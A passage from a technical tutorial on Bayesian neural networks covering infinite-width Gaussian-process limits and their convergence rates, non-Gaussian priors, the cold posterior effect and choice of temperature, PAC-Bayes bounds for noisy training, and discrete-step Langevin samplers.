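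Nobody would choose such a schedule, but a milder one such as T proportional to 1/N also lies outside the theorem. The result then depends on how the output scales with width. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) studies such questions using large deviations theory, which describes exponentially rare events. A function that is exponentially unlikely under the prior can dominate the posterior if its advantage in fitting the data is also exponential. In that case, the posterior concentrates near the minimisers of an explicit cost function instead of following the Gaussian-process formula.

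### Testing the limit with exact samples

Hron and colleagues also checked the theorem numerically. Markov chains would have left a doubt about whether the samples were correct, so they used rejection sampling, which has no such problem:

1. Draw all the weights of a network from the prior.
2. Compute the likelihood exp(−L/σ²), a number between 0 and 1.
3. Keep the network with that probability, and discard it otherwise.

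The remaining networks are independent, exact samples from the posterior. The test used fully connected networks with three hidden layers, the S-shaped activation erf and label-noise variance σ² = 0.01, which corresponds to T = 0.01. Hron and colleagues drew two million proposals at each of four widths.

| Width | Accepted samples | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,187 | 0.16% |
| 10 | 6,796 | 0.34% |
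| 100 | 8,348 | 0.42% |
| 1,000 | 8,596 | 0.43% |

At 100 evenly spaced test points, the sample mean and covariance got closer to the values given by the Gaussian-process formulas as the width grew. The predictions of the widest networks were indistinguishable by eye from the NNGP prediction, but clearly different from the prediction of the neural tangent kernel, which describes training without noise.

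The expected acceptance rate is the evidence, so the measured rates also show how the evidence changes with width. The rate nearly triples between widths 1 and 1,000, but it changes by only 3%, about two standard errors, between widths 100 and 1,000. By this measure, a network of width 100 is already close to the infinite-width limit on this small problem.

If the evidence falls to 10⁻²¹, the method needs about 10²¹ proposals for each accepted sample, so it cannot be extended much further. Matthews and colleagues used Markov chains for their comparisons, which reached 100 training points and networks with three hidden layers of 50 units. On one of these datasets, drawing two million samples took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took a few seconds. The two models disagreed only on a dataset of yacht hull measurements, which had six input dimensions, more than any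 of the others. The finite network predicted held-out data significantly better on that dataset, so disagreement with the limit need not be a defect of the network.

Both tests concern only the posterior. Comparing with networks trained by noisy gradient flow, as Naveh and colleagues did, also tests the training procedure.

### How fast the limit arrives

Hron and colleagues' theorem gives no rate of convergence. Trevisan (2023) gave the first rate for the posterior in *Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Weights Are Very Close to Gaussian Processes*. The paper measures error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance between draws from two distributions over all ways of pairing them. If the weights are Gaussian and the activation has bounded slope, this distance for the prior is at most a constant times 1/N at any finite set of inputs, provided that the limiting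 kernel matrices at those inputs are invertible. The same rate holds for the posterior if the matrices are invertible on the training and test inputs together. Without invertibility, the guaranteed rate is 1/√N in both cases.

A rate of 1/N is better than the central limit theorem would suggest. The running example shows where the improvement comes from. If we fix the input weights and draw only the output weights, the output at x is exactly Gaussian, with a random variance of

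K̂ = (2/N) Σⱼ φ(wⱼ·x)².

This empirical kernel has mean 1 and standard deviation √(5/N), so at width 100 it typically differs from its limiting value by 22%. The output distribution averages over these deviations, however, and the upward and downward ones cancel to first order, leaving a difference of order 1/N from the limiting distribution. For instance, the output's excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy its tails are compared with a Gaussian, is 15/N, or 0.15 at width 100. Trevisan's proof also starts from the Gaussian fluctuations of the empirical kernel.

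The proof requires invertibility because it takes the square root of the kernel matrix, which varies smoothly with the matrix only if the matrix is invertible. In the running example, the kernel matrix at the two inputs has eigenvalues 1.609 and 0.391, so the faster rate applies. If the test input were 2x, the matrix would be singular, because the network's output there would be exactly twice its output at x. The approximation would be no worse, since the first output determines the second. Trevisan leaves open whether the faster rate requires invertibility.

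The constants in these bounds depend on the data but not on the width. A lemma extends the bound from the prior to the posterior by treating the posterior as the prior reweighted by a bounded, Lipschitz likelihood, and the resulting bound has the evidence in its denominator. Dividing by the evidence loosens the bound only a little with one label. With 100 labels, the bound would be uninformative unless the network were astronomically wide, though the true error may be far smaller than the bound.

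Even for the prior, the guarantee weakens as the number of inputs grows. In *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026) studied an earlier bound of order 1/√N for networks with one hidden layer. Under a condition they verified for polynomial activations, the bound scales as √(n/N), where n is the number of inputs at which the network is compared with its limit. The width must therefore grow at least as fast as the number of inputs for the bound to be informative. Measuring the average error per input removes the dependence on n, and they used this to obtain a rate of 1/√N for the largest error over a bounded region of inputs.

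That result does not cover the ReLU, which is not a polynomial. For activations of bounded slope and inputs on a sphere, Wiederhold and colleagues list a bound on the largest error whose exponent is just below 1/(8d − 2). In ten dimensions this bound falls roughly as N^(−1/78), so making the network a million times wider would reduce it by only about 16%. A guarantee that holds for all inputs at once is therefore much weaker than one for a few chosen test points.

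### Priors with other limits

Neal's argument for one hidden layer requires only that the weights have finite variances, not that they be Gaussian, and *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes* (2026) states the theorem in this general form. For deep networks with non-Gaussian weights, *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) gives a convergence rate of 1/√N. The limit changes if the weights share a random scale or if their variance is infinite.

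Replacing the decay term γθ in the training equation with −T∇ log p(θ), where p is the prior density, lets noisy gradient flow sample other smooth priors. For a heavy-tailed prior, the pull from this term becomes weaker for very large weights, so a few of them can stay large.

**A random prior variance.** *Student-t Processes as Infinite-Width Limits of Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks* (Caporali, Favaro and Trevisan, 2025) treats one variance s as unknown. This variance multiplies both the prior variance of the last layer and the label-noise variance, and has an inverse-gamma prior with density proportional to s^(−a−1) exp(−b/s). For each fixed s, the limit is a Gaussian process. Averaging over the posterior of s gives a Student-t distribution with 2a + n degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian.

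The error bar now depends on the labels. In the running example, let the noise variance be s and the kernel values be 10s and 6.09s, so that s = 0.1 recovers the earlier case. With a = 2 and b = 0.1, the prior mean of s is 0.1. If the label is 1, the limiting posterior has a test mean of 0.554, as before, and a variance of 0.64. If the label is 3, the mean triples to 1.66. The variance also rises, to 2.25, because such a large label is evidence for a larger s. With s fixed at 0.1, the variance would be 0.663 for both labels.

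Caporali and colleagues prove convergence at a rate of 1/√N, but their proof requires b to exceed one and a half to two times the sum of the squared labels. The choice b = 0.1 is too small, and meeting the requirement on a large dataset would take a very informative prior. Convergence without a rate does not need this condition, because the likelihood is at most (2πs)^(−n/2), which has a finite average under any inverse-gamma prior, and that is enough for the ratio argument above. In noisy training s is the temperature T, so a sampler must alternate between updating the weights at fixed T and drawing a new T. Caporali and colleagues do this in their simulations, using a variant of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for the weights.

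**Dependent weights.** In Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025), *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, each hidden unit has a random variance common to all its outgoing weights. The infinite-width limit depends on how the total variance is spread over the units. If every unit's share vanishes as the layer grows, the limiting kernel is fixed and the limit is again a Gaussian process. This happens in one of the two simulated models, although its individual weights have heavy tails. In the other, the units' standard deviations follow a half-Cauchy distribution, and a few units keep a sizeable share of the variance at any width, so the limiting kernel remains random.

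Given the labels, the limit in the second model is a mixture of Gaussian-process posteriors, one for each possible kernel. With a single output, the posterior weight of a kernel is proportional to its prior probability times its evidence Z, so kernels that make the labels more probable get more weight. The ordinary limit lacks this form of learning. If the network has several outputs, they also remain dependent, because they share a random kernel.

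The result assumes that the layers become infinitely wide one after another, and the explicit formula also requires the random kernel matrix to be invertible with probability one. Apollonio and colleagues give sufficient conditions for this, such as linearly independent training inputs together with infinitely many units that keep a share of the variance. Their simulations used three training points and widths of up to 32 in the half-Cauchy model, where the posterior distributions approached the predicted ones.

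If the output weights have infinite variance, the central limit theorem does not apply. For symmetric α-stable weights, a family that includes the Gaussian (α = 2) and Cauchy (α = 1) distributions, the weights must shrink as N^(−1/α), and the output converges to an α-stable process. For α below 2, this process has no covariance function, so the regression formulas above cannot be used. Neal's heavy-tailed priors lead to limits of this kind.

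Loría and Bhadra (2023), in *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks*, found a way to compute with such a limit in the special case of a single hidden layer whose units output only +1 or −1. On n training inputs, such a unit can produce only certain patterns of signs. They give each pattern a random positive scale. For fixed scales, the process is Gaussian, and its kernel is a weighted sum over the patterns. A Markov chain samples the scales given the labels, and for each sample the usual regression formulas give the prediction. As with dependent weights, the kernel is random for α below 2 and so can adapt to the data.

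The number of patterns grows as n to the power of the input dimension, which limits the method to problems with two or three input dimensions. In experiments with one and two input dimensions, the method predicted functions with jumps better than Gaussian processes and finite Bayesian networks did.

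## Choosing the temperature

The label-noise variance is T and the prior variance of a weight is T/γ, so the effect of changing T depends on whether the weight decay γ changes with it. Researchers use "tempering" for two different operations.

### Tempering the likelihood or the whole posterior

Likelihood tempering changes γ in proportion to T, so the prior variance T/γ stays the same and only the likelihood exp(−L/T) becomes sharper or flatter. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* notes that for squared error, the result is an ordinary Bayesian posterior with a different label-noise variance.

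If γ stays fixed, lowering T sharpens the likelihood and narrows the prior. The resulting density is proportional to the T = 1 posterior raised to the power 1/T, and is called a cold posterior when T is below 1. Wenzel and colleagues call this "full" tempering, as opposed to "partial" tempering of the likelihood alone, and use it in all their experiments.

A cold posterior and a tempered likelihood are easy to confuse in code, where the noise and the weight decay are usually separate settings. Turning down the noise alone gives a cold posterior. Tempering the likelihood also requires multiplying the weight decay of every layer by the same factor as T.

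A calculation for the running example shows how much the two versions can differ. It takes the width to infinity at each fixed T, then varies T. The versions agree at T = 1, where the kernel values are K(x, x) = 1 and K(x, x′) = 0.609.

1. With the prior fixed, the kernel does not change, and the mean at the test input is 0.609/(1 + T).
2. With γ fixed, the prior variance of every weight is T times its value at T = 1, so a typical weight shrinks by a factor of √T. The output multiplies weights from two layers, so it shrinks by a factor of T, and the kernel by T².
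3. Putting the kernel T²K into the regression formula gives a mean of 0.609T²/(T² + T) = 0.609T/(1 + T).

| Prediction at x′ | T = 10 | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 | T → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, prior fixed | 0.055 | 0.304 | 0.554 | 0.603 | 0.609 |
| Variance, prior fixed | 0.966 | 0.815 | 0.663 | 0.633 | 0.629 |
| Mean, γ fixed | 0.554 | 0.304 | 0.055 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Variance, γ fixed | 66.3 | 0.815 | 0.0097 | 0.0001 | 0 |

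With the prior fixed, the mean is 0.554 at T = 0.1 and approaches 0.609 as T goes to zero. With γ fixed, the mean is 0.055 at T = 0.1 and approaches 0, because the prior variance falls as T² while the label-noise variance falls only as T. Cooling with γ fixed has the same effect on the mean as heating with the prior fixed, so the mean is also 0.055 at T = 10 with the prior fixed. The variances are very different, however, and the cold posterior with γ fixed is tightly concentrated around a wrong value.

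The collapse is faster in deeper networks. With h layers of weights, the kernel shrinks as T^h, so a network with two hidden layers has a mean of 0.007 at T = 0.1. In a linear model, which has a single layer of weights, the kernel and the label noise shrink at the same rate, so the mean does not change. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, derived this last result for Gaussian-process regression in general. Cooling the weights of a wide network is therefore different from cooling its limiting Gaussian process. Cooling the process keeps the mean and multiplies the variance by T, which in the running example would give a mean of 0.304 and a variance of 0.081 at T = 0.1.

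The order of the limits also matters. If the two versions agree at T = 0.01 instead of T = 1 and the width stays at 1,000, the decay is 5 for the output weights and 0.01 for the input weights. Cooling towards zero at fixed γ concentrates the posterior on the lowest-energy network. Each unit's penalty is at least √(5 × 0.01) = 0.224 times the size of its contribution to the output, so the energy is lowest when the output at x is 1 − 0.224 = 0.776. The input weights of all active units then point along x, which gives an output of 0.388 at x′. Taking the width to infinity first gives zero. At this decay setting, the lowest-energy network is the zero function only at widths of 20,000 or more.

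### High and low temperatures with the prior fixed

With more than one label, the temperature acts as a threshold. The eigenvectors of the kernel matrix K are patterns of values over the training inputs, and the eigenvalue λ of a pattern is its variance under the prior. The posterior mean at the training inputs is K(K + T·I)⁻¹y, which reproduces a fraction

λ/(λ + T)

of the labels' component along each pattern. Patterns with λ far above T are fitted almost fully, and patterns with λ far below T hardly at all.

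If both inputs of the running example have labels, the two patterns are the sum of the labels, with eigenvalue 1.609, and their difference, with eigenvalue 0.391. At T = 1 the network fits 62% of the sum and 28% of the difference. At T = 0.1 these fractions rise to 94% and 80%. The network fits less of the difference because the prior gives higher probability to functions with similar values at the two inputs.

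At very high T, all the fractions approach zero and the posterior approaches the prior. At very low T, they approach one, so every sampled function passes through the labels and the prior determines how the functions behave elsewhere. If the same input appears twice with different labels, no function can fit both, and the posterior mean at that input approaches the average of the two labels. Setting T to zero differs from taking this limit, because the result of noiseless training depends on the starting weights.

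### Matching the label noise

If the true function really is a draw from the prior, and the labels carry Gaussian noise of variance v, then the best temperature is T = v. The running example shows why. Given a noisy label y at x, the predicted mean at x′ is cy, with c = 0.609/(1 + T). Averaged over functions and noise, its squared error is

1 − 2 × 0.609c + (1 + v)c².

The error is smallest at c = 0.609/(1 + v), which corresponds to T = v. With v = 0.1, the error is 0.663 at this matched temperature, 0.731 at T = 1, and 0.666 in the limit of zero temperature. Setting T too low raises the error only slightly here because there is only one label and its noise is small.

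Adlam and colleagues tested the effect of assuming the wrong noise level on 100 synthetic data points with a true noise standard deviation of 0.1. They gave a Gaussian process the correct kernel and one of three noise levels, then varied the temperature of the whole posterior. With the correct noise level, T = 1 gave the best predictive score. The best temperature was below 1 when the assumed standard deviation was 1, and above 1 when it was 0.01. Changing the temperature this way leaves the mean unchanged, so it could correct only the error bars. Tempering only the likelihood would have restored the correct model.

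The noise variance is often unknown. If some inputs have two independent labels, it can be estimated as half the average squared difference between the two labels. Otherwise one can choose the T that gives the best predictions on held-out data or, in the infinite-width limit, the T that maximises the probability density of the training labels. That density is the evidence Z of the previous section times (2πT)^(−n/2). The factor is needed because Z alone always increases with T.

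The match T = v also depends on the prior. If the true function has four times the variance that the prior assumes, the same calculation gives a best temperature of v/4. So when a lower temperature works better, the reason may be that the prior is too narrow.

The same logic applies when the dataset grows with the width. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) study networks with a square activation, trained on labels from a "teacher" network of the same form. The width grows in proportion to the input dimension d, and the number of examples in proportion to d², so the network still learns features. They analyse noisy training in this regime and link it to Bayes-optimal learning, the best prediction possible given the data and the true prior.

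In Martin and colleagues' equation, the noise term is dB/√(βd), where β is an inverse temperature. For the cost (f − y)² and label noise of variance σ², the Gibbs density has the right likelihood when β = n/(2d²σ²), which stays of order one as the network grows. To match the Bayesian posterior, the student must also have as many units as the teacher, and the regulariser must match the distribution of the teacher's weights. The regulariser in their equation does not change with β, so lowering the noise alone gives a cold posterior. They find that the Gibbs density concentrates on the global minimisers of the regularised loss in the zero-temperature limit. These results rest on simplifying assumptions that they leave for later rigorous work.

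### What happened in trained networks

When the model, prior and sampler are all correct, cooling cannot improve the Bayes posterior on average. Wenzel and colleagues nevertheless found that cooling improved the predictions of two ordinary classifiers. Baldock and Marzari had already published a similar curve of performance against temperature in 2019.

In classification the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct class, so the Bayes posterior has T = 1. Wenzel and colleagues sampled a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which show objects from ten classes. Each run lasted 1,500 passes through the data and produced an ensemble of 27 networks. At T = 1 the ensemble classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, while a single network from ordinary training reached 92.2%. Accuracy and cross-entropy (the average loss per image) both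 improved once T fell below 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, the ensemble did better than the single network.

The second classifier labelled film reviews from the IMDB website as positive or negative. It reached 82.0% at T = 1 and did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

These are large departures from Bayes' rule. A temperature of 0.0001 has the same effect as counting every image 10,000 times and shrinking the prior standard deviation of each weight from 1 to 0.01. In the running example, this temperature would shrink the prediction to almost zero. With more data, the temperature must fall further before this happens. For a network with one hidden layer and fixed γ, the fitted fraction of a pattern is Tλ/(1 + Tλ), where λ is its eigenvalue at T = 1. If λ is 10,000, the fraction is still 91% at T = 0.001. A ResNet also has normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the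 network and largely cancel the effect of smaller weights.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, reached the opposite conclusion with a sampler that needs much more computation. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with gradients from the full dataset on 512 specialised processors. For CIFAR-10 they used 40,960 images and drew 240 samples from each of three chains after discarding the first 50. Each sample took 70,248 gradient steps, and the whole run needed as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. At T = 1, the resulting ensemble was more accurate than either a single trained network or an ensemble of 50 separately trained ones.

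To test the effect of temperature, they ran this sampler on the film reviews, with one chain of 40 samples at each of six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. Accuracy and log-likelihood were best at T = 1, although colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. For CIFAR-10, they instead reran Wenzel and colleagues' code with and without data augmentation, which gives the network randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image. They also compared batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, with filter response normalisation, which treats each image separately.

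| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 | Cross-entropy at T = 1 | Cross-entropy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped in both runs with augmentation and hurt in both runs without it. On the film reviews, which were used without augmentation, the same code with its default settings gave 85.5% at T = 1, compared with about 81% in the original experiment. Poor tuning may therefore account for part of the effect in that experiment.

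Low temperatures can still help when the test inputs differ from the training inputs. Izmailov and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units on handwritten digits and added noise to the test images. At one noise level, ordinary training kept an accuracy of about 60%, while a single sample at T = 1 fell to about 20%. At T = 0.001 the sampler did about as well as ordinary training. They attribute the lower accuracy at T = 1 to the samples having a higher training loss than an optimised network. Averaging many samples makes up for this on clean images, but not on noisy ones.

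### Why might cooling help?

**Data augmentation.** Judging from the table, augmentation is the most likely explanation for the result of the image experiment. Standard code averages the log-likelihood over the altered copies of an image, so that an image counts once however many copies the network sees. Izmailov and colleagues think a lower temperature may be reasonable because the copies add information. Wenzel and colleagues instead interpret the averaged log-likelihood as a lower bound on the log-likelihood of a model that includes the random alterations, and conclude that the number of examples should stay at n.

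Data augmentation cannot fully explain the cold posterior effect. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) cites Nabarro and colleagues (2022) as showing that the effect can persist when the model treats augmentation in a properly Bayesian way. When Wenzel and colleagues ran the ResNet without augmentation or batch normalisation, accuracy was 87.8% at T = 0.019 and 87.1% at T = 1, and the cross-entropies were almost equal. Wenzel and colleagues called the result slightly inconclusive. The gain of 0.7 points is at most a weak cold posterior effect, compared with a gain of about four points with augmentation.

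**Curated labels.** The creators of benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 remove ambiguous images and check the labels, so a second labeller would nearly always agree with the first. Adlam and colleagues argue that the usual models assume much more disagreement, and that cooling corrects this. In one two-class example, the model gave a 2% chance that two labels of the same input would differ, and cooling to T = 0.01 reduced it to about 0.4%. They also found a cold posterior effect in a Gaussian-process classifier with the kernel of an infinitely wide network, trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, so the effect does not require a finite network.

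Wenzel and colleagues consider the likelihood an unlikely cause because the same likelihood works well in ordinary training. This argument is not strong, because ordinary training fits a single set of weights and can reach very confident predictions, while a posterior also includes the many less confident networks that still have a reasonably high likelihood.

A better objection is that cooling a classifier gives a likelihood that doesn't correspond to any model of the labels. For squared error, raising the likelihood to the power 1/T gives another Gaussian likelihood with a smaller variance, but class probabilities raised to that power generally no longer add up to 1. At T = ½, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, which add up to 0.82, while 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 0.5. Dividing by the total would change the posterior, because the total depends on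 the weights. Adlam and colleagues accept that cooling has no exact Bayesian equivalent in classification, but think it may still better reflect people's real beliefs about the labels.

For noisy gradient flow with squared error, every cold posterior is the exact posterior of a model with label-noise variance T and prior variance T/γ. This largely explains why cold posteriors can predict better. If cooling at fixed γ improves the predictions, the original model had the wrong noise level, the wrong prior or both. Varying T alone changes both variances, so it cannot show which was wrong. It is better to tune T and T/γ separately.

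**Poor priors.** Wenzel and colleagues drew ResNets from their prior, which gives every weight variance 1, and found that a typical draw put nearly all the training images into the same few classes. This is unrealistic for photographs, but changing the prior variance did not remove the cold posterior effect. In fully connected networks, the best temperature fell as they added layers or units. One possible reason is that, with unit-variance weights, functions drawn from the prior grow with the width. With one hidden layer, the prior variance of the output is proportional to NT² at fixed γ, so cooling to T = 1/√N would bring it back to order one.

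The shape of the prior may matter too. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), a review, cites work by Fortuin and colleagues in which heavy-tailed priors reduced the effect. Izmailov and colleagues, however, found little difference between three priors on the film reviews, with accuracies of 86.6% for a Gaussian, 86.3% for a mixture of Gaussians and 86.9% for the heavier-tailed logistic distribution.

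In a broader comparison in 2026, Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers on three image datasets without augmentation. They used seven approximate methods, temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, and four priors ranging from the Gaussian to the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. The curves for the four priors nearly overlapped. They tested only simple families with fixed settings, so they do not conclude that priors are unimportant. They point out that Fortuin and colleagues also saw little sensitivity to the prior when using a factorised approximation instead of a sampler.

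The effect also appears outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports experiments with agents that learn by trial and error, using a Bayesian network to predict future rewards. Across 50 runs at each of five temperatures, lower temperatures were associated with higher scores on a set of small video games. Careful labelling of photographs cannot explain this result. The paper also cites a proof that tempering does not affect predictive performance under certain conditions, including a large sample. An agent starts with very little data, so its temperature can matter more.

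**Inexact sampling.** A sampler with large steps and small batches adds noise and can run hotter than its nominal temperature, so lowering T might only bring it back to the intended posterior. Izmailov and colleagues raise this possibility for the sampler used by Wenzel and colleagues, who had already tested for it. On small networks with data generated from the prior, their sampler agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and both did best at T = 1. On CIFAR-10, cold posteriors remained best for batch sizes from 32 to 256. They also estimated that an infinitely large ensemble at T = 1 would have a cross-entropy of 0.341, still worse than the cold ensembles. The table above is further evidence against this explanation, since one sampler produced opposite results with and without augmentation.

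With cruder inference methods, the cold posterior effect depends strongly on the method. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the effect was pronounced for the factorised approximation, which treats the weights as independent, and varied for a Gaussian approximation around a single trained network. It was weak for ensembles of networks that repel each other in weight space, and somewhat clearer when the repulsion acted on their predictions. None of the seven methods was a long-run sampler, so these results describe approximations and cannot establish how the exact posterior behaves.

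Of the four explanations, augmentation has the most direct support for the original image experiment, and approximation error has the most direct support for factorised methods. Neither explains the effect in the Gaussian-process classifier, where an unrealistic model of the labels is a more plausible cause. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* concludes that the effect has not been fully explained. Cheng and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the inference method first, then tune the temperature on held-out data, and then try other simple priors.

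### A limit on overfitting at any time and width

Temperature also limits how much a network can overfit. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, proved a bound on the gap between test and training error that holds throughout noisy training, whether or not the weights have reached equilibrium. It requires a smooth loss, starting weights drawn from the prior, and weight decay proportional to T, as in likelihood tempering. The error can be any measure between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of wrong classifications. Averaged over the noise in training,

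test error − training error ≤ √( (E₀[L]/T + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ),

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set. E₀[L] is the average loss of a network drawn from the prior. Neither the training time nor the number of weights appears.

The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far training has moved the distribution of the weights. This divergence, KL(p‖q), is the average of ln(p/q) under p, and it is zero only if p and q agree. Let p₀ be the prior, p_t the distribution at time t, and p_∞ = p₀ exp(−L/T)/Z the Gibbs distribution.

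1. The divergence from the Gibbs distribution never increases during training, so KL(p_t‖p_∞) ≤ KL(p₀‖p_∞). Harel and colleagues describe this as a generalised second law of thermodynamics.
2. Inserting the formula for p_∞ gives KL(p_t‖p₀) = KL(p_t‖p_∞) − E_t[L]/T − ln Z, where E_t is the average at time t.
3. The same formula gives KL(p₀‖p_∞) = E₀[L]/T + ln Z.
4. Combining the three, Z cancels and KL(p_t‖p₀) ≤ (E₀[L] − E_t[L])/T, which is at most E₀[L]/T.

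A high temperature keeps the distribution over networks close to one chosen before seeing the data. The proof then concludes with a standard result, called a PAC-Bayes bound, which shows that training error is a reliable guide to test error if the two distributions are close.

The running example, with labels of ±1 and a prior output variance of 1, shows when the bound is informative. Its average initial loss is 1 per example, so E₀[L] = n, and the bound is close to √(1/(2T)) for a large dataset.

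| Temperature T | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.07 |

Random guessing between two classes has an error of 0.5, so the bound is useful only if T is above 2. More data at the same T does not improve the bound. Harel and colleagues average the loss over the n examples, so their inverse temperature β equals n/T, and their condition is that β must be at most of order n. Width affects the bound only through the initial loss, which the standard output scaling keeps at order one.

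A model can still learn at a temperature as high as 100. For example, in linear regression with 10 inputs, 100,000 examples and a prior output variance of 1, the nonzero eigenvalues of the kernel matrix are about n/10 = 10,000, so the model fits 99% of the learnable part of the labels at this temperature. Harel and colleagues reach the same conclusion for linear regression with d inputs. In the units used here, noise hardly affects the fit and the bound is small when T is far above 1 and far below n/d.

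For neural networks, the training error plus the bound stayed below 0.5 at some noise levels on several small two-class problems, including versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The bounds were not tight. A second version of the theorem covers a single training run instead of the average, but it replaces the average initial loss with the largest possible initial loss. That loss is infinite for squared error with a Gaussian prior, so the second version gives no information in that case.

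The bound limits the gap between training and test error, but not the test error itself. With clean labels the best temperature may be 0.01, where the bound is 7.1 and therefore uninformative, since the gap cannot exceed 1. Raising T to 10 would guarantee a small gap, but might do so only by increasing the training error. The bound is most useful when there is nothing to learn, as when the two classes are assigned at random. The test error is then 0.5, so at T = 10 the average training error on a large dataset must be at least 0.28, regardless of the network's width or training time.

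## Running the sampler in discrete steps and checking it

The training equation describes continuous motion, but a computer has to move the weights in steps. The simplest method holds the gradient fixed for a short time η, the step size or learning rate, and then recomputes it. Over that time Brownian motion has variance η, so the update is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η(∇L(θₖ) + γθₖ) + √(2Tη) ξₖ,

where ξₖ is a vector of fresh standard Gaussian numbers. Naveh and colleagues use this rule with the gradient of the full dataset. The noise scales with √η, so anyone who divides the step by 4 must divide the noise term by only 2.

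A run then goes as follows:

1. Draw starting weights from the prior, separately for each of several runs.
2. Take steps until the outputs stop drifting, and discard this early part, known as the burn-in.
3. Continue, saving the weights at regular intervals. This thinning saves storage, because the weights hardly change from one step to the next.
4. Compute the output of every saved network at the test inputs. The mean and variance of these outputs, over time and over runs, estimate the posterior mean and variance.

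We should average the outputs, not the weights. For example, a single linear unit with output au gives 1 both at a = u = 1 and at a = u = −1, but averaging those weights gives a = u = 0 and therefore an output of 0.

These sampling runs are long. *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022), with T and η both set to 0.001, used a burn-in of 100,000 to a million steps, then averaged the test loss over samples taken every 1,000 to 10,000 steps. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports chains of about ten million samples for each experimental point.

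### The error from a finite step

A quadratic energy shows how large the error is. Let E = hθ²/2 for a single weight, where h is the curvature. The update becomes

θₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)θₖ + √(2Tη) ξₖ.

In the stationary distribution the variance v is the same before and after a step, so v = (1 − ηh)²v + 2Tη. Solving for v gives

v = T/(h(1 − ηh/2)).

The exact variance is T/h, which is 0.25 for the earlier one-weight check, where h = 2 and T = 0.5. With step size η = 0.1 the sampler gives 0.278, which is 11% too high, and with η = 0.05 it gives 0.263. The mean is correct at both step sizes.

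Each step multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If η exceeds 2/h, this factor is below −1, and the weight overshoots the minimum by more each time. A network has many curvatures, and the largest one sets the limit on η. Near a good fit in the running example, the largest curvature approximately equals the neural tangent kernel of the training input with itself, which is about N/2 in the standard parameterisation. For N = 1,000 and T = 0.01, weight decay raises it to about 505, so η must stay below about 0.004. This limit shrinks as 1/N. Moving the factor √(2/N) into the network makes the largest curvature about 2 at any width, so the limit is close to 1.

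In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) found the same 1/N limit for noiseless training with squared error when all layers share one learning rate. With cross-entropy loss, training remains stable for learning rates up to order 1/√N, because the outputs can grow while the gradients stay bounded. Stability is necessary but not sufficient for a sampler, since the variance is already twice its correct value at η = 1/h.

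The error also differs between inputs, so checking only test predictions can miss it. Fixing the input weights of the running example at random values makes the energy exactly quadratic in the output weights. With N = 1,000, T = 0.01 and η = 0.001 in the standard parameterisation, the output variance is then 34% too high at the training input. At the test input it is less than 1% too high, because most of the variance there comes from directions in which the only curvature is the weight decay of 5.

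When all the layers move, the curvature grows with the weights without bound. For example, suppose a linear unit with output au and label 1 starts at a = u = 10, with η = 0.1. Ignoring noise and decay, the first step takes both weights to −89 and the second to about 70,000, whereas under the continuous equation they would decrease smoothly. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, cite a theorem that this kind of sampler diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly, and show that the gradient of a deep linear network's loss does so. A small step makes divergence rare enough that it may never occur in a run of practical length, but no fixed step rules it out.

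### Momentum and the accept-or-reject correction

Momentum lets the weights travel further in one direction before noise turns them around. Each weight gets a momentum r, and a friction constant c slows it down:

r ← (1 − ηc) r − η∇E(θ) + √(2cTη) ξ,

θ ← θ + ηr.

For small steps, the weights settle into the same Gibbs distribution for any positive friction c, and each momentum settles into a Gaussian of variance T. Wenzel and colleagues used this version. The weight update multiplies the gradient by η², so η² acts as the learning rate. On the quadratic energy with light friction, η² must stay below about 4/h, so in the standard parameterisation its upper limit still shrinks as 1/N.

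An accept-or-reject test, the Metropolis–Hastings correction, removes the step-size error altogether. For the sampler without momentum, treat the updated weights θ′ as a proposal, and accept them with probability

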